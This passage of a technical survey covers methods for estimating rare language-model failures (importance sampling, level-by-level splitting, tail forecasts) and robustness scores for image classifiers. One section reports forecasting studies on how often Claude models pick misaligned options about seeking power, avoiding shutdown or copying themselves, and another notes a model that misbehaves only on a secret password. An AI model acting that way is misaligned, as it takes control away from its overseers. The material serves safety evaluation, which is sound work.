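OpenAI does not expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. For three of the four models, the sample was about 200,000 conversations each, which at a rate of one in 200,000 would contain one case on average and often none.

Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, they could expect to find new kinds that occurred at a rate of at least one in about 35,000 replies. In a retrospective check, the audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This result is encouraging but covers only one, fairly common misbehaviour.

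OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance that a million replayed conversations contain no such failure is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10 million conversations, an evaluator needs to sample about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the resulting bias.

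### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to make that correction. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x to a given prompt, and q(x) the probability that an altered model, which fails more often, writes the same reply. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P(failure) = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)

The sum on the right is an average over replies from the altered model, so the analyst can estimate it by generating such replies, weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x) and every other reply by zero, and taking the mean. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are failures, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated failure probability is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A few hundred replies are enough for this estimate, whereas direct sampling would take 10,000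 replies to produce one failure on average.

The identity holds only if the altered model can produce every failing reply that the original can. The estimate omits any kind of failure that the altered model never produces. If the altered model produces a kind of failure too rarely, one such reply can have a weight thousands of times larger than the others, and the estimate then depends on whether the sample includes it. The best altered model would therefore fail in the same ways as the original and in the same proportions, but far more often.

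The weighted failures could also help set the alarm threshold, since the company's 10,000 harmless replies contain no information about the miss rate. Suppose guided sampling produces 400 failing replies and the monitor scores 40 of them below the threshold. If the original model is relatively likely to produce those 40, so that they carry a quarter of the total weight, the estimated miss rate is 25% rather than the unweighted 10%. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the altered model resembles the original, but the company would have some scores from failures, which it previously lacked.

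In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to five open-weight models. They first sent each of 313 harmful requests to each model 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when restricted to its most likely reply, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random replies. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. A test that makes each request once would miss most of these failures.

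The researchers then altered the models by shifting their internal activations, and mixed these versions with the originals to limit the importance weights. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 directly sampled replies would contain no failures 95% of the time.

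The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful reply, so it does not test the method's much smaller estimates, some of which were below one in a billion. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a judge model to classify replies as harmful. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the estimate leaves it out. The guardrail-based bounds of C-SafeGen have the same limitation.

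*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model instead of the altered one. The method regularly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the failure. In experiments on safety-related tasks, its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from direct sampling.

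### Raising the severity level step by step

Another approach replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Choose severity levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ, where Lₘ is the failure itself. To reach the last level, a reply must reach all the lower ones, so

P(severity ≥ Lₘ) = P(severity ≥ L₁) × P(severity ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × … × P(severity ≥ Lₘ, given ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

The analyst starts with 100 random prompts, scores the severity of the replies, and sets L₁ so that the top ten replies reach it. Small random changes to those ten prompts produce 90 more, and the sampler rejects any change that lowers the severity below L₁. The acceptance rule also keeps the prompts in the same proportions as among all prompts above L₁. The analyst then uses the top ten of this new set of 100 to set L₂, and repeats the process for higher levels.

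Suppose the analyst completes three levels in this way, each with probability 0.1, and then finds that 25 of the 100 current samples are failures. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 25/100 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000. If every changed prompt needs one new reply, this takes 100 + 3 × 90 = 370 replies. The same number of direct samples would contain no failure 91% of the time.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a tool built on this method. The tool needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. The paper studies replies that go on far too long and replies that repeat themselves. RARETRAP computes each prompt of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, so the sampler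 can move in small steps.

The researchers tested ten open-weight and two commercial models. The table shows some of their results for overlong replies, all with prompts based on the same small model.

| Model | Length that counts as a failure (tokens) | Estimated probability | Replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
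| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning effort | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |

The last row has the same form as the worked example, but with 1,000 samples at each level. The levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 233 of the final 1,000 samples reached 6,000 tokens, which gives an estimate of 0.000233. A direct sample of 3,700 replies would contain about one such reply on average, so the method mainly improved the estimate's precision. Claude's low figures are hard to compare with the others because its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

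In all four settings where Eshra and colleagues could check the method by direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which need more levels, each adding its own error to the product.

### A once-in-a-hundred-trillion story

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer failures in a very small model, TinyStories-8M. The model was trained on simple children's stories, so text that was hard to read counted as a failure. They measured difficulty with a standard readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences.

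The experiment sampled continuations of one fixed story opening. At each step, the sampler cut the current continuation short, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured difficult text. This preference increased over ten stages, and reweighting the results then recovered the original model's probabilities. The guided run used about 8 million continuations, compared with 4.2 million for direct sampling. Both took roughly 400 million tokens, because a guided step rewrites only half of the text on average.

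Direct sampling with 4.2 million continuations can hardly measure anything rarer than one in a million. A summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that the guided run reached text with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Nobody can check that estimate directly, but Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full run with those from its first half, and some of the rarest differed by nearly 100%. They think the order of magnitude is probably right.

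Many of the most difficult stories consisted largely of repeated syllables rather than the sophisticated prose one might expect. One had a character whose name was "Tru" followed by dozens of "ru"s. Such long words produce a very poor readability score. Guided sampling finds whatever raises the score it targets, so an analyst should read the failures before relying on their probability.

The readability index also made the search easier because it rises gradually. Dorman and colleagues point out that a property that is nearly always zero can't guide the sampler, so the analyst needs a smoother substitute that correlates with it. The company has this problem because a reply either contains another customer's file or doesn't. It might instead measure the probability that the assistant's next step opens the wrong customer's folder. The sampler could still miss any leaks that happen without a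 rise in that probability.

### Lower bounds with a proof

The estimates above all have sampling error. For a single prompt, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the failure probability that is certain to be correct. They treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a path is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens. Once a partial reply is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too, so the branch's whole probability counts toward the failure probability. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true failure probability.

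The tree is far too large to search completely, so the program starts with branches that its analysis of the model's activations flags as risky. If that analysis is poor, the lower bound on the failure probability is less useful but still valid, just as the guarantee in conformal prediction holds even with a poor model. In one experiment with a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no failures and gave a 95% interval from 0 to about 5%, while the tree search proved that the probability was at least about four in ten million. For another prompt and model, some of the proven bounds were below one in a trillion trillion, too low to be of practical use.

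A lower bound can show that a failure is possible, and the search also produces examples of the failure. But the company needs an upper bound to show that leaks are rare enough. In the experiment above, the true probability could still have been anywhere between four in ten million and 5%.

### When the search finds nothing

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows what happens when the sampler cannot reach the failure. Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They determined the true values from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input type, but allowed each estimator only 65,536 model runs.

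Two of the estimators used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other two fitted distributions to the models' internal values and extrapolated. The better of these split each internal state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and recombined them across inputs, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than both kinds of extrapolation. The simpler extrapolation, which fitted a normal distribution, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

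Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because a search that finds no failure usually gives an estimate of zero. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search will find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Similarly, if a model misbehaved only on a secret password, failing to find the password would not be evidence that it doesn't exist.

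Zero estimates also complicated the comparison between methods. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

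Parulekar and Liu also moved the level-by-level search from the text into the model's internal activations, where the sampler can make small continuous changes. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the better extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might sensibly prefer it, as van Dantzig preferred a dike that was too high to one that was too low. Neither method requires finding a real input that causes the failure, but both rely on assumptions about how the activations are distributed.

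### Which prompts the probability covers

Like the 3/n bound, these estimates hold only for the kind of prompts tested, and rewording a prompt can change them greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in seven million to one in 700 with the riskiest wording. Harmful answers did appear sooner when the researchers sampled answers to the wordings with the highest estimates.

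In RARETRAP, basing the prompts on a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using their estimates to compare models on the same prompts, not to forecast how often a failure will happen in use. Replay comes closer to such a forecast because real users wrote the prompts, but they wrote them for the previous model. If the company gives its assistant access to a second database, its old conversations contain no requests that use it, so replaying them, however many times, would not measure how often the assistant leaks a file from that database.

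## Forecasts of rare outputs from Claude models

Guided sampling can measure how often a model fails on a given prompt, even if it fails only once in a million replies. But the riskiest prompt users will send after release is probably not in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models.

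### A probability behind each harmless reply

A developer who sends 1,000 prompts, gets one reply to each and finds no failures has 1,000 identical results, and can conclude little more than the 3/n bound. But each prompt also has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it contains the failure. A prompt that produces the failure once in a billion tries and one that produces it once in fifty will both usually get a harmless reply, though the second is far more worrying. Measuring p for each prompt gives 1,000 different numbers, and the analyst can extrapolate their tail without having seen a single failure.

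Jones and colleagues measured p in three ways. First, they chose a harmful sentence and computed the probability that the model replies with exactly that sentence. Second, they took only the most informative word in the sentence and computed its probability given the words before it, which assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Third, they sampled many replies and counted how many contained that word.

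The first two need only one pass through the model and can measure probabilities far below one in a billion. However, they don't count replies that give the same information in other ways. Sampling comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but 100 replies can't measure a probability much below 1%.

### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Measure p for each of m prompts and convert it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Unlike p, which cannot exceed 1, this score has no upper limit.
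2. Estimate S, the share of all prompts that score higher, for each of the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest score the estimate is i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b to those ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Find the score that one prompt in n exceeds by setting S = 1/n. This gives Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

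The formula in the original paper has the wrong sign for b, which contradicts the line above it. The paper also does not state the estimate in the second step. In the latest version of their paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked it out from the points in one of the original paper's graphs.

Q(n) is the return level for n prompts. The method is a form of peaks over threshold. The base threshold is just below the tenth-highest score, the scale σ is −1/a, and the analyst fixes the shape parameter ξ at 0.

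The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have p of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast lowers it by the same proportion for each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Forecast p for the riskiest prompt |
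|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| 10 million | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 |

In the test, even the riskiest prompts would fail only about once in 10,000 tries, but among ten million prompts, the developer should expect one that fails about one time in six.

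### Reasons to expect a straight line

If ln S follows a straight line, the scores have an exponential tail, so their maxima approach the Gumbel distribution, the ξ = 0 case of the theorem on maxima. Jones and colleagues point out that many distributions have this limit. But the theorem also allows heavy tails and tails with an upper limit, so it isn't enough by itself to justify choosing ξ = 0.

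Their other argument is an analogy with training. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over the text it should predict, and the logarithm of this loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Picking the riskiest of n prompts is also a crude kind of optimization, so increasing n might act like adding training steps. In that case, −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest prompt would rise linearly with ln n, as the maximum of n exponential scores does.

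The analogy is loose, because training improves a model step by step, while each random prompt is independent of the ones before it. Better evidence is that the measured scores often lie close to a line. When Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling replies, many, but not all, of the tails were roughly straight.

### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk is the highest p among n prompts, and the forecast for it is Q(n) converted back to a probability.

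The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.5. To estimate it, the analyst finds the n at which the forecast reaches that level and takes 1/n. In the worked example, about one prompt in 2.6 million has a p above 0.1, and about one in 2.4 billion has a p above 0.5.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one reply to each of n prompts:

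aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw n random values of p, using the measured values for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for rarer ones. In the worked example, the risk is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 74% for a million. The riskiest of those million prompts would cause the failure only about 7% of the time, but small probabilities add up across many prompts. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably cause the failure would miss most of this risk.

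### The test on dangerous information

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out information about it. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that contained the key word, since an attacker who knew it would not need to ask. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

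For worst-query risk, the researchers split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the highest p in the deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which makes −ln p log-normal, and extrapolated from that.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

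| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was nevertheless 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures are correct, the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives 86% instead of 72%, but that figure is for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

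Errors of this size matter less than they seem to, because many of the probabilities were tiny. The model would almost never produce any given exact sentence, and mistaking 10⁻²² for 10⁻²⁰ has no practical consequence. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below 0.02. But much of the test covered probabilities far below those that would worry a developer.

The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line errs towards caution. The baseline's tail depends mostly on ordinary prompts in the middle of the distribution.

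When the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the line's average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of 100 prompts but the top 1% of 1,000, so a larger test set moves the base threshold further into the tail. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

### How often a prompt passes a fixed level

For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word, which is higher than that of the full sentence. They made forecasts only for levels that fewer than one in m prompts exceed, so that a typical test set of m prompts would contain no such prompt. They repeated this with 1,000 random test sets for each substance.

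The baseline was off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 prompts and 11,000 with 1,000. A curve that is moderately too low at each n reaches a given level at far too large an n, so it can greatly underestimate the frequency. The line was off by a factor of six or seven.

Averaging forecasts over many test sets reduced the line's error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude but hardly changed the baseline's error. Much of the line's error therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test set, while the baseline's error was mostly systematic. A developer with only one test set can't average forecasts this way, but can reduce the random error by testing more prompts.

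The forecasts of aggregate risk used 1,000 prompts to predict the risk in deployments of up to 500,000. Each substance had only 100,000 prompts, so the larger deployments reused some, which slightly lowers the true risk against which the forecasts were compared. The line's error rose only from 1.1 to 1.4 as the deployment grew from 10,000 to 500,000 prompts.

### Counting words in real replies

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled replies instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 replies to each when too few prompts had produced the key word. They left out substances for which at least one of the first 100 prompts succeeded half the time.

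The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest p in the test set would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. In 75% of the cases where p stayed below 0.5 in the test set but passed it in deployment, the forecast was above 0.5. The log-normal baseline could not make forecasts here because too many prompts had a measured p of zero.

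This test was closer to real use, and the forecasts were accurate enough to be useful. It was also easier, because the deployment sets were at most 100 times larger than the test sets and the riskiest prompts already failed often enough to measure. Extending it to failures that occur once in a million replies would require ways of measuring p with fewer samples, such as importance sampling. Because only the ten highest scores affect the line, Jones and colleagues also suggest that developers stop sampling a prompt early once its score is clearly outside the top ten.

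### Choices about power and shutdown

Another set of tests examined what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. Companies usually give an assistant a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role and manner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, covering 15 tones and 21 fields such as medicine and sales. Under each prompt, the model being tested answered questions by choosing between two options, one of them misaligned.

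There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option, and the forecast was for the system prompt that raised p most.

The method's average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those for which no system prompt in the test set had raised p above 0.5. The errors on those questions were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

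In forecasting how many system prompts would make the misaligned option the more likely one, the line was wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, while the baseline was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions rather than taking actions, and Jones and colleagues caution that its answers might not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

The researchers also tested the forecasts on a practical decision. A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attack prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the highest p reached by the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were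 right 79% of the time.

### What ten points can support

Jones and colleagues say that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test set because they use only ten scores, and that these scores might not reach the extreme part of the tail. They leave uncertainty intervals to future work.

By a rough calculation, such intervals would be wide. With ten exceedances, the estimated scale of an exponential tail has a relative standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. Allowing for that error alone, the 95% interval in the worked example runs from about 0.001 to 0.08 for 100,000 prompts. For ten million prompts it runs from about 0.007 to 0.5, so the developer would not know whether the riskiest prompt succeeds rarely or half the time.

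The interval would be even wider if the shape parameter ξ were estimated instead of fixed. Ten points are far too few to estimate ξ, so there is a good practical reason to fix it, but its true value remains uncertain. If the tail in the worked example had ξ = −0.1 or ξ = 0.1 beyond the thousandth prompt, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.008 or 0.037 instead of 0.017. For a billion prompts, it would be 0.09 or 0.95.

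No test extrapolated by more than a factor of 900, or about three tenfold steps. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six, and a bend in the trend that is too slight to notice over three steps can dominate the result after six. Jones and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that forecasting for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph.

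Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the scores were exchangeable by design, and they did not study distribution shift. They hope that past prompts will often represent future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They see both extrapolation and the alternative, searching directly for prompts that cause the failure, as imperfect. A direct search can find failures too rare ever to happen in use and miss others that will happen.

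### The highest score as a live alarm

Jones and colleagues also propose using the method after release, though they did not test this. The operator would measure p for incoming prompts and track the highest value so far, as a sign of how close the model has come to the failure. The operator would then use the fitted line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. In the worked example, the highest p should reach 1% after about 51,000 prompts. The operator could also refit the line as scores arrive, check whether the tail is still straight, and notice changes in what users ask.

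The alarm threshold an operator derives from this forecast depends on what the alarm is for. One purpose is to detect when the forecast no longer holds. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the next 10,000 prompts, the threshold is the return level for about 200,000 prompts, which is p = 0.027 in the worked example. A prompt above that level is either due to chance or a sign that the tail has changed.

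The other purpose is to stop individual failures, and p suits this better than most alarm scores because it is the probability of the failure itself. Suppose the company with the customer-file assistant could measure p for every prompt before sending the reply. If holding a reply for review costs 5 euros and a failure costs 500,000 euros, review is worthwhile whenever p is above 5/500,000, or one in 100,000. This threshold depends only on the two costs, so an error in the tail fit would not change it.

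The number of replies to review and the number of leaks missed would still depend on the tail. If the company's prompts followed the worked example, a billion of them would cause about 1,330 leaks with no alarm in place. With the threshold at one in 100,000, reviewers would check about 3.6 million replies, or one in 280, and miss about 28 leaks. If the company raised the threshold to 1%, reviewers would check only about 20,000 replies but miss 63% of the leaks, because most leaks would come from the many prompts with p below 1%.

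Measuring p is the main obstacle. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 by sampling takes hundreds of thousands of replies to each prompt, which is impossible in live use. The probability of a fixed sentence is quick to compute, but a leak can take many forms. The company would probably need a fast classifier, with scores calibrated against careful measurements of p on a sample of prompts. Errors in that calibration would shift the threshold. The company would also need an interval around the forecast and a test on new prompts, as Spotorno and colleagues recommend for any threshold based on a tail fit.

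### Later work on the method

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell and colleagues, calls the original work's reliance on fixed sentences a limitation and offers importance-sampling estimates to overcome it. They estimated the probability of any harmful answer to each of 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of the requests to forecast the worst-query risk for the rest. The forecasts matched the results well. But they took the share of requests below each level of risk directly from the measured values and fitted no tail, so this tested the probability estimates and not extrapolation. The test was also easy because the requests came in families of 25 rewordings and were split at random, so nearly every request in the larger group had another version in the group used to make the forecasts.

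Pernice and Aranguri (2026) suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect the variety of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour, because each score comes from a different prompt. This is a fair description of the method, but it need not be a fault, since the variety of users' prompts is part of the risk a developer wants to forecast. However, a line fitted to one collection of prompts may not apply to another. In Jones and colleagues' main test, a single instruction produced all the prompts for a given substance, so those prompts probably varied less than real users' requests.

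Schwarzer and Niekum came closest to a replication. They did not repeat the tests on dangerous substances, because that would have required releasing material that people could misuse. In one of their own tests, they took real user prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, and the forecast of the highest risk was too low for every model.

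## Neural networks and conformal guarantees under deliberate attack

The forecasts for Claude models treat the riskiest prompt in a deployment as the largest of many random draws. This describes accidental failures well, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Unlike traders who unintentionally change the tail of losses by all reacting to the same limit, an attacker searches the tail on purpose and can find inputs that chance would almost never produce.

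*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with guaranteed stability, notes that harmful changes to an input take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. To see why, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the d numbers that make up an image. A random change to the image typically moves the score only 1/√d as much as the worst change of the same size. An ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, so the worst change is about 388 times as effective as a typical one. Even the most effective of a million random changes has only 1.2% of the worst change's effect, and the most effective of a billion has 1.5%.

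The distribution of these random effects ends at the worst case, so its shape parameter ξ is negative. But ξ equals −2/(d − 1), or about −0.000013, which no realistic sample could distinguish from zero. A tail fitted to random changes therefore cannot locate the worst case, which an attacker can reach directly.

### The CLEVER score

A change too small to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Known attacks give only an upper limit on the smallest change that would do this to a given image, because a better attack might need a smaller one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower limit without running any attack.

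A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let g be the lead of the chosen class over a rival. If g is 6 and a change of size 1 can never reduce it by more than 20, the image must change by at least 6/20 = 0.3 before the rival wins. The 20 is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of g anywhere near the image. Computing it exactly for a large network is impractical, so CLEVER estimates it in five steps:

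1. Pick 1,024 random points within a fixed distance of the image and compute the size of the gradient of g at each, which is the slope in the steepest direction.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 slopes.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
4. Fit the limit distribution from the theorem on maxima with a negative ξ, and take the upper limit of the fitted tail as the steepest slope.
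5. Divide g by that slope.

Using gradients removes the difficulty in the weighted-sum example, because a gradient already points in the worst direction. But the points are still random, and the sample can miss a small region where the slope is much steeper. The estimated upper limit on the slope is then too low, and the classifier looks safer than it is. A standard test accepted nearly all of CLEVER's fits, but a good fit to temperatures before the June 2021 heatwave had also given an upper limit that was too low.

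A CLEVER score is wrong if it exceeds the size of a change that already fools the classifier. Weng and colleagues found such errors for at most 4% of images on two of the three large networks they tested, and for up to 25% on the third, Inception-v3, though these were usually small. The scores were worse for one small network, where they averaged 0.60 against the runner-up class even though an attack had needed an average change of only 0.26. The true error rates could be higher, since a stronger attack might expose more mistakes.

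### The objection about masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample adds a step that rounds each number in the image to one of 255 levels, so the classifier's output moves in small jumps with flat stretches between them. Nearly every sampled gradient is then zero, an effect called gradient masking, and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust even though it is about as easy to fool as before.

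A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so it is outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which give the function a Lipschitz constant. If each random point has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing on a ramp, all 512,000 points miss the ramps 99.95% of the time. Rounding errors can also hide gradients, and CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

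Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes an image and can compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent. In a test on a 121-layer network with the runner-up class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarse colour rounding and 0.115 with image compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

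This reply answers the rounding example well. However, Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking may be able to correct for it. The reply gives no way to detect masking that the designer has overlooked.

### Checking CLEVER against exact values

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) presents a method that finds the true slope for small networks and uses it to measure CLEVER's error directly. The table shows some of the paper's results for networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s and for networks trained on artificial data.

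| Method | Error in the slope, digits | Error in the slope, artificial data | Seconds, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at random points | −42% | −33% | 0.3 |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% | 21 |
| Upper bound from linear programming | +39% | +362% | 0.2 |
| Exact method | 0 | 0 | 69 |

A slope estimate that is 37% too low makes the estimated safe distance 59% too large. On the digits, the tail fit removed only about an eighth of the error left by taking the largest sampled slope. The linear-programming bound had an error of similar size on the digits and took about a ninetieth of CLEVER's time. It can never make a network look safer than it is, but it was far too pessimistic on the artificial data.

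*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable comparison, in which CLEVER's average error was about −1%. But CLEVER estimated a slope of 127 at one stage of training and below 4 at every other stage, and only a method with guaranteed bounds could show that the 127 was wrong.

Other researchers build networks whose slope has a known limit from the start. Brau and colleagues explain that if the scores of such a network have Lipschitz constant L, no change smaller than

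lead of the top class/(L√2)

can alter its answer. The √2 allows for a change that lowers the top score and raises the next one together. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, the image is safe from any change smaller than about 0.5. Running the network once gives this figure, with no sampling and no tail to fit.

The guarantee covers stability, not correctness, so a wrong answer can also be certified. It is also hard to extend to language models, because most are transformers, and the slope of a transformer's standard attention layer has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against changes as large as those certified for older image networks.

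### A rejection test with a proof

In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (January 2025), the French group of Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues combined a tail fit with a limit on the slope. Their test, SPADE, lets a classifier decline to answer, and they claim that it provably rejects attacked images.

The classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images get nearby embeddings. SPADE's alarm score is the distance from a new image's embedding to that of a close neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. For each class, Atienza and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest such distances in the training data, which gives an alarm threshold B that the scores of genuine images exceed with a small probability τ.

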